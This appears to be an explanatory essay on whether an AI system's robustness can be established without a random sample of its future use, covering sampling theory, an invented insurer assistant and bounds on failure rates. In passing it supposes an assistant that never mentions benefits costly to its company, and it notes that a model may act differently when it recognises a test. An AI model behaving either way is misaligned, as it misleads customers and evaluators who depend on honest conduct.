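# Can an AI system's robustness be established without a random sample of its future use?

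## The question and the terms it depends on

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps performing well when the conditions of its use change. Here it concerns trained systems, which learn their behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. To make a spam filter, for example, developers collect emails that people have already labelled as spam or other mail, and a training procedure adjusts the filter until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. The assistants that companies build on large language models (systems that produce text in reply to text) are trained in a similar way on a far larger scale.

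Developers can learn little from a trained system's code about how it will handle a message it hasn't seen before, so they test it. They run the system on a test set, which is a collection of cases with known right answers, and report the share it gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Buyers and users usually want to know how the system will do later on their own cases, but the score comes from different cases.

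Competence is how well a system performs a given kind of task when someone asks it to and conditions are suitable. Robustness is how far that competence holds up when inputs, users or surroundings change within a stated range. The range matters because no system holds up under every change. For example, a filter for English email may work well on messages with misspellings but fail on messages written in Finnish.

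### Held-out data and the assumption behind it

Testing a system on the examples that trained it would be nearly worthless, since a flexible enough system can reproduce the right answers to those examples and fail on everything else. Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe the usual remedy in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Developers split their data, train the system on one part, and don't look at the other part until the system is final. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The success rate on the unseen part is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on further cases from the same source, meaning that overestimates and underestimates would cancel over many repetitions of the draw. If developers check the held-out part, adjust the system and check again, they are using that part to choose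 the system, and their estimate will tend to be too high.

Holding data back guards against memorised answers, but it doesn't ensure that the test cases come from the same source as the cases the system will handle in use. Developers typically split one collection at random, so both parts share any peculiarities of that collection. If all the email came from one university in 2019, the test measures accuracy on that university's email in 2019. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes testing from deployment because the cases a system handles in use may come from a different population.

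The standard theory connects the collection to later use by assuming that every case, whether in training, in testing or after release, is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution, which gives each possible case its chance of turning up. Statisticians call such cases independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that the outcome of one draw does not change the chances at the next, and identical distribution means that each kind of case has the same chance at every draw. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) writes traditional theory's assumption about later use as q* = p*, where p* is the distribution behind the training examples and q* is the distribution in deployment. Held-out accuracy then estimates accuracy in use. If the two distributions may differ, getting from one to the other requires "strong assumptions about how P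 and Q are related", according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

The assumption fails in ordinary ways. After a hailstorm, an insurer receives hundreds of near-identical claims in one day, and those claims are not independent. Sometimes the system changes the inputs it later receives. In an example from *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a program predicts congestion on a network link, operators use the predictions to reroute traffic, and the rerouting makes the predictions wrong.

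The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) goes further and calls the assumption "broken beyond repair" for systems that generate text. It argues in part that each reply in a conversation shapes the next, and that test items should be unlike anything the system saw in training. The second point is a good reason to separate test data from training data, but it doesn't establish how the test items relate to later use, which a forecast depends on.

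The assumption "is not directly testable" (Freiesleben and Zezulka 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). Freiesleben and Zezulka treat it as a guide for collecting data and as a limit on the population for which an estimate is valid. They also note that a weaker condition can be enough, namely that the test data are a random sample from an underlying population.

### Random samples and convenience samples

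The population here is the deployment distribution, which is the set of cases a system will encounter in use, each weighted by how often it occurs. A random sample is drawn so that every case in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, though the chances need not be equal. Statistics Canada's teaching page *3.2 Sampling* illustrates the simplest form with a telephone book of 10,000 entries. A researcher numbers the entries, has a computer generate 2,000 random numbers between 1 and 10,000, and takes the entries that match.

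Because a random sample is selected by chance, inferences from it can be valid without a model of the population. Beaumont (2025), in *Handling non-probability sample data*, lists this among the reasons random samples gradually became standard in national statistical offices after a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

Random sampling requires a list of the units to be sampled. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* describes survey populations as consisting of a finite number of well-defined units. A census could in principle count them all. No such list exists for the requests an assistant will receive next year. An insurer can draw a random sample of last month's requests, but that sample can't establish whether next year's will be similar. Releasing a new assistant may itself change what customers ask.

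Testers often use a convenience sample, which consists of cases chosen because they were available, with unknown chances of selection. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took their items exclusively from readily accessible datasets. They found that 17.1% used random sampling at least in part and 7.0% used it exclusively. Even when benchmark makers sampled at random, they drew from a task space they had defined themselves, which need not resemble actual use.

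The same review uses the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how a convenient source of test questions can mislead. Candidates can't use a calculator, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A system's score on old AIME papers would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

### One assistant, three scores

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that answers customers' requests (the figures are invented). The requests fall into case types, groups of cases that share features likely to affect success. Routine requests, such as a change of address, make up 90% of the total, and the assistant answers 98% of them correctly. Unusual requests, perhaps about a car that the customer has lent to a neighbour, make up 9%, and it gets 80% of those right. The remaining 1% are rare, for instance a fire in a house halfway through its sale, and here it manages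 only 40%. Its true accuracy in deployment is the average of these rates, weighted by the shares:

0.90 × 98% + 0.09 × 80% + 0.01 × 40% = 95.8%

The insurer does not know this figure. It has only a benchmark, whose makers included extra difficult cases, and logs from customers who volunteered to share their conversations.

| Source of the cases | Routine | Unusual | Rare | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
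| Deployment | 90% | 9% | 1% | 95.8% |
| Benchmark | 60% | 30% | 10% | 86.8% |
| Volunteers' logs | 98% | 2% | 0% | 97.6% |

Every row shows the same assistant, with the same success rate on each type of request. Only the mix of cases differs, which changes the score by more than ten points. The scoring is correct, and a larger test with the same mix would not remove the difference.

The insurer can see two scores, and the volunteers' score is much closer to the truth. But it is less informative about rare requests, because the logs contain none. The benchmark score is nine points off, but breaking its results down by type reveals the 40%.

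A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025) gives the example of a model that is trained on patients at a few hospitals and then used at many. The insurer's case is mild, since only the shares change. In reality the success rates could change too. Volunteers may word even routine requests more clearly than other customers do, and next year customers may make a type of request that nobody has thought of.

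### What a score may support

People use test scores to support three claims that are easy to confuse: that the system gets a certain share of the test items right, that it will get about the same share right on average in deployment, and that it performs acceptably on every type of case that matters.

The claim about the items needs the least support. If the scoring is sound, 86.8% correctly describes how the assistant did on the benchmark. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates this "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark. Two language models may differ significantly on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, without enough evidence that they differ on the broader universe, because that estimate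 must also allow for chance in which questions were included.

Generalized accuracy can differ from accuracy in deployment. For the insurer's benchmark, the broader universe would be requests in the same 60:30:10 mix, so adding questions from that mix would bring the estimate closer to 86.8%, not to the deployment average of 95.8%. A claim about the deployment average needs the deployment shares or a sample that reflects them. Researchers often skip this step. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) remarks that they tend to read benchmark scores "naively as task performance".

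The claim about case types can be false even if the average is correct. If customers send 100,000 requests in a year, the assistant will get about 4,200 wrong, and 600 of those errors will be among 1,000 rare requests. An insurer that wanted at least 75% correct on every type would have to reject the assistant, whatever its average. A random sample would be slow to expose the problem, since 500 requests would include only about five rare ones. The insurer and the people affected by the assistant's errors should decide which types matter and what is acceptable on each. Robustness is closer to the claim about case types than to the average, because a strong average on common cases can hide a weak result elsewhere.

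### What "established" could mean

The strictest standard is proof. Hornischer describes what this would involve for a program that reads handwritten digits. The program is robust at a given image if it gives the same label to every image within a fixed distance, measured by how much the pixels differ. This is a precise property to prove for one image, but requiring it at every realistic image can force the program to make mistakes. Suppose that small changes can turn a picture of a 2 into a picture of a 7, with a realistic image at each step. If the label must survive every small change, the program has to call the 7 a 2 as well. Hornischer concludes that requiring a fixed margin everywhere is too strong, and considers a probabilistic version more promising. An insurer would face a further obstacle because it has no formal definition of a correct answer to a customer. A proof about small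 changes to known requests would also not show which requests customers will send.

A statistical bound is less demanding. It might put accuracy in deployment at 94% or more, using a method that is wrong at most one time in twenty. Grote and colleagues describe guarantees of this kind, in which the probability of an appreciable gap between the success rate on the sample and the true accuracy stays below a small value that depends on the sample size. The guarantee applies before the sample is drawn, so an unlucky sample can still be misleading. It also covers only the distribution the sample came from.

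In practice, the evidence often only has to be strong enough to support a particular decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that a rule for turning a score into a decision has to reflect the benefits and costs, be fair across subgroups and not harm the wider system. How much evidence the insurer needs depends on its plan. If the assistant will answer routine requests and staff will take the rest, the insurer needs good evidence about routine requests and a reliable way to recognise them. The 40% matters much less under that plan than it would if the assistant worked alone.

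The question is whether anyone can establish, by one of these standards, that a system will remain competent over a stated range of future cases when no random sample of those cases is available. Several other kinds of evidence can be used. The insurer can use statistical methods to correct the benchmark or the volunteers' logs for how their cases were selected. It can run controlled experiments in which it rewords requests or asks people to search for inputs on which the assistant fails. Before releasing a new assistant, it can give it the openings of past customers' conversations and score its replies. Systems already in use provide records of errors and complaints. Researchers can also study how a system arrives at its correct answers, to judge whether the same process is likely to work on untested cases. Using any of this evidence requires a stated range of cases, and the choice of range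 depends on what users expect the system to do.

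## Conceptual analysis: trustworthiness as robust competence at what users expect

People trust someone or something to do a particular thing. Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, use the form common in philosophy, "A trusts B to do X". They add that B must be competent at X for A to have good reason for this trust, whatever else is required. A customer may have good reason to trust the insurer's assistant to explain a policy but not to draft a will.

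Whether a trained system deserves its users' trust depends on which capabilities they expect it to have, whether it has them, and whether those capabilities hold across the conditions of use. A system can fail on any one of these alone, and each kind of failure needs a different remedy.

Suppose the insurer has a list of what the assistant must do, and the assistant does everything on it, however customers word their messages. The list doesn't include registering a claim. Customers who describe a burst pipe assume they have made one, and some miss the deadline. The insurer tested carefully for the wrong things. It could solve much of the problem by telling customers what the assistant doesn't do.

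Alternatively, the list may be right and include working out what a customer has to pay towards a repair when two policies overlap. If the assistant gets this wrong however the question is worded, its behaviour is stable but it lacks the capability. Another assistant might have the capability but lack robustness, doing the sum correctly when the customer gives the figures in order but failing when they are scattered through a long, upset message. More practice at the calculation might not help this assistant much, but a form with a box for each figure might.

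### How people form expectations of a machine

Users rarely see a list of tested capabilities, and instead try the system a few times and generalise. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, explain why this goes wrong by quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He said in 2023 that when we see a person do something, we can quickly judge what else that person can do, but that our ways of "generalizing from a performance to a competence" don't apply to AI systems.

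The judgement works for people because the judge already knows a lot about people. A driving test takes less than an hour and covers a few roads. The examiner can rely on it because the candidate sees, learns and gets tired in much the same way as millions of other drivers, and those who can manage a roundabout and a hill start can usually manage an unfamiliar street. Most of the evidence comes from those other drivers, so the test only has to show that the candidate is like them.

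A new language model has no comparable population behind it. Earlier models offer some guidance, but a change in training can alter which abilities go together. The model's training data may also have included the test questions and their answers, on a scale that no human candidate could match. A person who can't do a task well will often notice and say so. Israelsen and colleagues observe that autonomous systems generally lack this awareness of their own limits. They propose building systems that calculate and report those limits, but acknowledge that the reports can be wrong.

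Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these generalisations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples of people changing their beliefs about one question after seeing how another was answered, across 79 tasks from two large benchmarks. The generalisations were regular enough for a language-processing model to predict. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Impressive answers can lead people to rely on a model more widely, including where it fails.

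In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues examined whether language models make errors on the questions people expect to be difficult. They compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks that included addition, anagrams and science questions. The models tended to do better on questions that people found easy. But the researchers found no level of difficulty, even among the easiest questions, at which the models made no errors or people could reliably spot them. Older models often avoided answering, whereas the larger and more heavily tuned ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

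Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the error rates don't show how often a 2026 model errs on easy questions. The method still applies, because researchers have to measure expectations as well as the system to find out whether those expectations are accurate.

Presentation also affects users' expectations. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) cites research in which people formed relationships with human-like machines similar to those they form with other people. For users, human-like behaviour may even compensate for low reliability. An insurer that gives its assistant a name and a sympathetic manner may therefore raise expectations without improving the answers.

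Not every expectation should become a requirement. If one customer expects the assistant to forecast the weather, the insurer hasn't failed by leaving that out. The insurer bears more responsibility for leaving out claim registration if thousands of customers expect it, particularly if the design of its website encouraged that expectation. Surveys can show what users expect, but the insurer still has to decide which expectations to meet and which to correct.

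### What it is for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin by asking whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be a lucky guess, and one wrong verdict in a dim room doesn't show that he lacks the ability. Even a long run of correct verdicts can mislead, because Kevin may have memorised these vases, or he may be sorting them by condition in a collection where the most damaged vases happen to be the forgeries.

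Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability takes account of luck, poor conditions and coincidence. A model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, it succeeds reliably across a range of queries whenever it "tries" to. Queries are the individual cases, such as pairs of numbers to add. Background conditions include the wording around the query and the procedure that selects the model's output. In their sense, a model tries to add if the best explanation of its output is that it is adding, which doesn't require it to have a will.

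They suggest testing this by changing the input. The output should change if the difference matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?". If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the word "plus" replaces the sign. Now suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question. The answer to the original question is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 24 replaces 23, because the model is following the instruction instead of adding.

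The same thing happens in research. Harding and Sharadin describe work from 2019 on BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT's performance fell on examples the researchers wrote so that those rules would give the wrong answer.

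Under this definition a capability can be very fragile, because the definition requires success only in *some* background conditions. A model that adds correctly with only one carefully worded prompt still has the ability to add. That is enough for a researcher who wants to know what a model could do, but a customer who doesn't know the prompt also needs to know whether the model adds correctly with other prompts.

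The definition also affects how evaluators count failures. Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding outputs that fail the test for trying and calculating success on the rest. If the assistant receives 1,000 requests, tries on 700 and gets 686 right, it succeeds on 98% of its attempts but only 68.6% of the requests. Some of the other 300 outputs may be refusals. Others may be answers that changed when a tester reworded the question, which a study of robustness should count as failures. Harding and Sharadin do warn against strong claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries. To forecast how the assistant will perform in use, the insurer would need both percentages.

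They acknowledge that their test has limits. It can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs. In translation, almost any change to the text matters to the task, so there are few irrelevant changes to try. Sometimes researchers will have to examine the model's internal workings instead.

Kevin's case also shows that a capability can exist in one setting without extending to a wider one. If an auctioneer only hands him vases he has memorised, he can detect forgeries in that job, although he has no general ability to do so. Harding and Sharadin distinguish such deployment-specific abilities from generic ones. A system that has memorised the answers to every request it will receive would do its job well, but it is hard to know that no other request will arrive.

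Vashistha and Farahi instead call a model competent at a class of decisions if no other model would achieve a higher expected benefit. On a task where even the best possible model often errs, a system could meet this standard and still be too unreliable to use, so the insurer also needs an absolute standard. Across 400 simulated data sets of 15,000 cases each, they compared a classifier whose stated probabilities matched the real frequencies with one whose probabilities were wrong but put the cases in the right order. The second led to better decisions. If staff only need to know which claims to check first, the insurer should therefore test whether the system orders claims correctly rather than whether its probabilities are accurate.

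### Robustness to which changes, and with how much loss

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that calling something simply "robust", as people do with a coffee machine in ordinary speech, leaves too much out. They define robustness as a relation between a target that should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy, and a modifier that changes, such as the lighting in the images the model receives. A claim of robustness also needs a domain, which is the range of changes to the modifier, and a tolerance, which is how much the target may vary.

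One of their examples is a model for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. During development it performed as well as certified ophthalmologists, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor lighting. The clinics needed to know whether the model was robust to the lighting in their own rooms, and they would have learned very little from a general claim that it was robust.

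For accuracy, one way to write the idea is

A(m₀) − A(m) ≤ t for every m in D

where A(m) is accuracy under conditions m, m₀ is the conditions of the test, D is the range of changes and t is the largest acceptable fall. If D or t is missing, nobody can say whether the claim is true.

In the insurer example, whose figures are invented, whether the assistant counts as robust depends on how large a fall in accuracy the insurer accepts and which mixes of requests D includes. After a storm, routine, unusual and rare requests might make up 85%, 10% and 5% of the total, and the assistant's accuracy would fall from 95.8% to 93.3%. The assistant is robust to this change if the insurer accepts a fall of three points, but not if the limit is two. If D also includes a mix as hard as the benchmark's, accuracy falls by nine points and the assistant fails under either limit.

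The choice of target also matters, because stability helps only if the stable level is high enough. Accuracy on rare requests is 40% whatever their share, so it is completely robust to changes in the mix of requests but still unacceptable.

Somebody has to choose these values. In Grote and colleagues' summary of this account, the range depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context, and the acceptable loss depends on how serious errors are. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less variation for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

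The definition is also counterfactual. A model can be robust to a change that nobody ever makes, provided its performance would remain stable if somebody did. A tester can therefore produce the poor lighting deliberately and get evidence about robustness without a sample of future use. But the experiment supports only the claim that accuracy holds over D. The insurer also needs to know that future requests will fall within D, and it can't learn that by testing the assistant.

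### Hornischer's impossibility result

Hornischer proves that no useful system can meet the simplest form of the demand that a trustworthy system be robust around every input it could receive. His first theorem is based on the picture of a 2 that turns gradually into a 7.

The theorem assumes that a continuous path of realistic inputs connects any two realistic inputs. It also assumes that if the system shows a trustworthy behaviour on one input, it shows that behaviour on every input within a fixed margin of it. It follows that the system shows the behaviour on all realistic inputs or on none.

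To see why, suppose the system calls image s a 2 but doesn't call image t a 2. Suppose also that the path between them is 5 units long and every image on it has a margin of 0.1. If we divide the path into 51 equal steps, each is slightly shorter than 0.1. Since the system calls s a 2, it must give the image one step away the same label. The same holds for each later step, so the system must also call t a 2, which contradicts the assumption that it doesn't. The argument works for any smaller positive margin, but takes more steps.

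Hornischer's main theorem needs neither the path nor a measure of distance. "Similar" can mean whatever suits the system, such as two prompts with the same meaning. The theorem relies on four principles that look reasonable individually:

- **Factivity.** If a system shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows that behaviour on the input itself.
- **Robustness.** If a system shows a trustworthy behaviour on an input, it shows it robustly there.
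- **Countermodels.** If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is at least one input on which it is robustly absent. If a program's 7s are trustworthy, for example, there should be some image, perhaps a clearly written 2, that it robustly doesn't call a 7.
- **Moore-closure.** If a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the system's resistance to tricks that would produce it. A system is resistant on an input if it either shows the behaviour there or robustly doesn't.

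Together they imply that a trustworthy behaviour has no borderline cases. For any given input, the system shows the behaviour on all similar inputs or on none of them.

The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument in the theory of knowledge that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. Suppose the program doesn't call a borderline image a 7 but does call a similar image a 7. Then the program isn't resistant on the borderline image. By Moore-closure, resistance is itself a trustworthy behaviour, so Countermodels requires some image on which resistance is robustly absent. On that image the program would robustly not say 7, yet it would say 7 on a similar image. This is a contradiction, so there can be no such borderline image. The Robustness principle excludes borderline cases on the other side, where the program says 7 but wouldn't on a similar image.

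Hornischer then compares three ways of defining "robustly", each of which has a drawback. Uniform robustness uses the same margin for every input. It satisfies all four principles, which leads to the trivial result that within any group of inputs connected by small steps, the behaviour is either always present or always absent. This is harmless when a wide gap separates the groups. For example, a spam filter could meet the standard if all realistic spam looked very different from all other email. But some tasks have no such gap, and a user who insists on a fixed margin for them is asking for a program that can't tell the categories apart.

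Non-uniform robustness requires some margin for every input, but the margin can vary and may be tiny near the boundary. This version avoids the trivial result by giving up Countermodels. For example, a program might report a stop sign when its score for an image is above 0.9. An image with a score of 0.9001 meets this requirement, because sufficiently small changes leave its score above 0.9. Resistance fails only for images exactly on the boundary, and a boundary never fills a whole region, so resistance is not *robustly* absent anywhere.

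This standard is too easy to meet. The scores of typical neural networks vary continuously with the input, so almost any such network is robust in this sense, regardless of its training. A margin smaller than a computer can represent offers no practical protection. Requiring a minimum margin would bring back the uniform version and its problem.

Probabilistic robustness replaces the margin with a sample of nearby inputs, in which closer inputs are more likely. A behaviour is robust at an input if its probability in that sample is above a threshold, say 70%. This gives up Factivity, since a behaviour can be common among an input's neighbours but absent on the input itself. Hornischer shows that a weaker form of Factivity is plausible here, and that combined with the other three principles it still leads to triviality when the threshold is at least one half. Probabilistic robustness must therefore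 give up another principle, which in his example is Countermodels.

That example has two inputs, a and b, and a threshold of two thirds. The system shows the behaviour only on a. Sampling around a returns a with probability three quarters, so the behaviour is robust there. Sampling around b returns each input with probability one half. The absence of the behaviour therefore has probability one quarter around a and one half around b. Both are below the threshold, so neither input can serve as the robust counterexample that Countermodels requires. The system's positive behaviour is still robust, even though b is a borderline case.

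The probabilistic version is the most useful of the three because it allows borderline cases without counting every classifier as robust. The definition is still unfinished, because a combination of robust behaviours may not itself be robust. With a threshold of 90%, an assistant that gives the right amount 92% of the time and the right deadline 92% of the time is robust on each, but it could give both correctly only 85% of the time, so its complete reply would not be robust.

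In Hornischer's version, the probabilities can reflect similarity alone, which an analyst can specify without data on use. A result based on such probabilities, like a proof about known requests, would therefore give the insurer no estimate of the assistant's accuracy next year.

### Whether trust also needs good will

Manzini and colleagues would regard robust competence as too narrow a basis for trust. They distinguish trust from reliance, which means predicting something's behaviour from its past performance. Trust also requires a belief about the other party's motives or commitments. On one philosophical account, this is the belief that the other party has good will towards the person trusting them. On another, it is the belief that the other party has made a commitment and will do what they ought to do.

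The insurer's assistant might answer every question correctly, in any wording, but never mention a benefit that would cost the company money. A test of its answers would find no mistakes. Manzini and colleagues therefore hold that justified trust depends on alignment as well as competence. By alignment they mean how far the interests, values and incentives of assistants, developers and users fit together. They include developers because users are trusting a company as well as its product, and the company's interests may conflict with the users'.

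Some philosophers reply that talk of trusting AI is a category error, because a machine has no motives or commitments and so can't betray anyone. Manzini and colleagues offer several answers. People can trust a system indirectly, by trusting those who built or checked it. Many users feel that they trust a system even though they know it isn't a moral agent. And AI systems are often too unpredictable for plain reliance, which leaves users with the kind of uncertainty that trust involves.

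Robust competence is necessary for trust, as Vashistha and Farahi's minimum condition implies, even if trust also requires good will or alignment. An assistant that miscalculates what a customer must pay doesn't deserve trust with the calculation, however good its aims are. Manzini and colleagues themselves include competence among the things that trust involves at a minimum.

Widening the list of expectations can meet part of the objection. Customers presumably expect the assistant to mention a benefit they are entitled to, so the insurer or an outside auditor can test whether it does, even when the benefit is expensive. That turns one aspect of alignment into a capability with a stated range. The test doesn't cover the company's incentives, which could lead it to change the assistant afterwards. Manzini and colleagues look to evidence about organisational practices and third-party governance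 for those, as well as the assistant's design. A customer who can't judge a company's motives may still have reason for confidence if regulators can inspect the assistant and penalise the company for misleading people.

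## What a random sample guarantees and what is lost without one

### The guarantee

Suppose the insurer draws 1,000 of last month's requests at random, asks experts to check the assistant's replies, and finds that 958 are correct. Chance alone decided which requests went into the sample, so the insurer can work out how far 95.8% is likely to be from the success rate for the whole month. The usual approximate formula for a 95% confidence interval is

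p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the success rate in the sample and n is the number of cases. Here the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 94.6% to 97.0%. If the insurer repeated the exercise many times with new samples, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula contains the size of the sample but not the size of the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough to judge a pot of any size if the soup has been stirred well.

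The margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size n, so the insurer would need 4,000 requests to halve it. For rare failures, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses a simpler version of the interval. Testers can rearrange it to plan a sample, using n ≈ z²p/d², where p is the expected failure rate, d is the acceptable margin and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a failure rate of about 0.5% to within 0.25 percentage points takes roughly 3,100 random cases.

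When a test finds no failures, the interval formula gives a margin of zero, so it can't be used. Testers can instead find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

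Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials. *R-BED* (2026) lists 29 trials without a failure for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to eight collections of prompts that researchers use to test whether language models will give harmful replies. A model that gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts could still have a true rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful replies to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, one of the eight collections. These bounds assume that the prompts were drawn at random, but researchers wrote or selected them, so the bounds don't apply to the prompts that users send.

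The trials also have to be independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting several invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, because a system that reads one correctly will probably read the others correctly too. In an extreme case, 300 invoices from 30 templates might count as only 30 trials, and the rule of three would then give a bound of about 10% instead of 1%.

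### An average can hide a type that always fails

These bounds apply to the average over the sampled population. Suppose the insurer tests another assistant on 299 random requests and finds no errors. The insurer can then be 95% confident that the assistant fails on less than 1% of all requests. But rare requests make up 1% of the total, so an assistant that failed on all of them and no others would have a failure rate of 1%. It would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, because the probability that 299 random requests include no rare ones is 0.99²⁹⁹.

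Bounding the failure rate on rare requests at 1% would take 299 randomly chosen rare requests with no failures. To get that many by sampling from all requests, the insurer would have to draw about 30,000. If it can recognise rare requests in its records, it can sample them separately and draw only the 299. That is still random sampling, because every request has a known chance of selection. Without separate sampling, its sample of 1,000 would include only about ten rare requests. If the assistant got four of the ten right, an exact 95% interval for its success rate on rare requests would run from 12% to 74%.

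Sampling by type works only for types that somebody has thought of. A random sample can also help testers estimate the risk from the rest. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The calculation uses the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once, because a sample with many one-off failures has probably missed others. If 1,000 random sessions include 12 types of failure that each appear once, testers can expect roughly 1.2% of further sessions to contain a new type. The paper tests its bound in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each of which draws 3,000 sessions at random from a recorded set of 4,961. A tester who picks sessions by hand can't rely on the same bound.

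### Why deployment rarely supplies such a sample

Next year's requests may differ from last month's for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which mutated so that many of its early symptoms stopped being useful for predicting the disease. Even a valid random sample of patients from the first months of the pandemic would have been a poor guide to later patients.

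Even past requests may not all be available to sample. Some customers refuse to let a company read their conversations, privacy rules may require it to delete others, and a filter may have blocked some messages before the assistant received them. As Meng points out, a survey that selects people at random still gets answers only from those who choose to respond. If customers with complicated or embarrassing problems refuse more often, a random sample of the remaining conversations will underrepresent those problems.

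Releasing a system can also change the cases it receives. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the effect of predictions on what they predict "performativity". A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as in the earlier example of network congestion. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2020), gives the example of a bank that charges people more because its model rates them as risky. The higher payments can make them more likely to default.

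Users of generative systems adapt too. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants wrote prompts to make an image generator reproduce a target picture. Those using DALL-E 3 were more likely to reuse and refine their earlier prompts than those using a less capable model. Prompts collected from users of the weaker model would therefore have been an imperfect sample of what users would send to the stronger one.

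Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying model θ. If φ is the model now in use, the available data come from D(φ), while the performance that matters for a new model θ is its performance on D(θ). In terms of accuracy, their decomposition is

A(θ, D(θ)) = A(θ, D(φ)) + [A(θ, D(θ)) − A(θ, D(φ))]

The company can measure the first term on the right by running the new model on current cases. The term in brackets is the effect of the new model changing which cases arise, and the company can't observe it before release.

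Suppose the insurer's new assistant is better on every type of request. Customers notice that it can handle harder questions and start asking more of them, so the mix of requests changes from 90% routine, 9% unusual and 1% rare to 80% routine, 16% unusual and 4% rare.

| Assistant | Routine | Unusual | Rare | Accuracy on current mix | Accuracy on later mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 98% | 80% | 40% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
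| New | 99% | 85% | 55% | 97.3% | 95.0% |

A test on a random sample of current requests would lead the insurer to expect the new assistant to be about 97.3% accurate. Its accuracy after release would be 95.0%, which is lower than the old assistant's score before the change. The new assistant would still be better than the old one, but the insurer's forecast would be wrong by more than two percentage points.

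The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that feedback of this kind made economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, three other economists replied in the 1950s that a correct public forecast can exist, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. But to find that forecast, a forecaster needs to know how people will respond. Companies more often retrain a model on new data after each release. Under strict mathematical conditions, including a limit on how strongly the model affects its data, repeated retraining settles on a model that is the best available for the cases its own release produces. A random sample of those cases would then give a valid estimate of that model's performance on them, but in general it would not show how any other model would perform after release.

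A random sample of ordinary use can also miss failures that people trying to exploit a system would seek out. An assistant might wrongly approve a claim only when the customer uses one unusual wording, which occurs once in 10,000 requests. A random sample of 1,000 would probably miss it, but a fraudster who discovers the wording can use it every time, so the failure rate among ordinary customers is a poor guide to the losses. Even if the sampled requests are representative, the replies may not be, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

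### Treating benchmark questions as a sample

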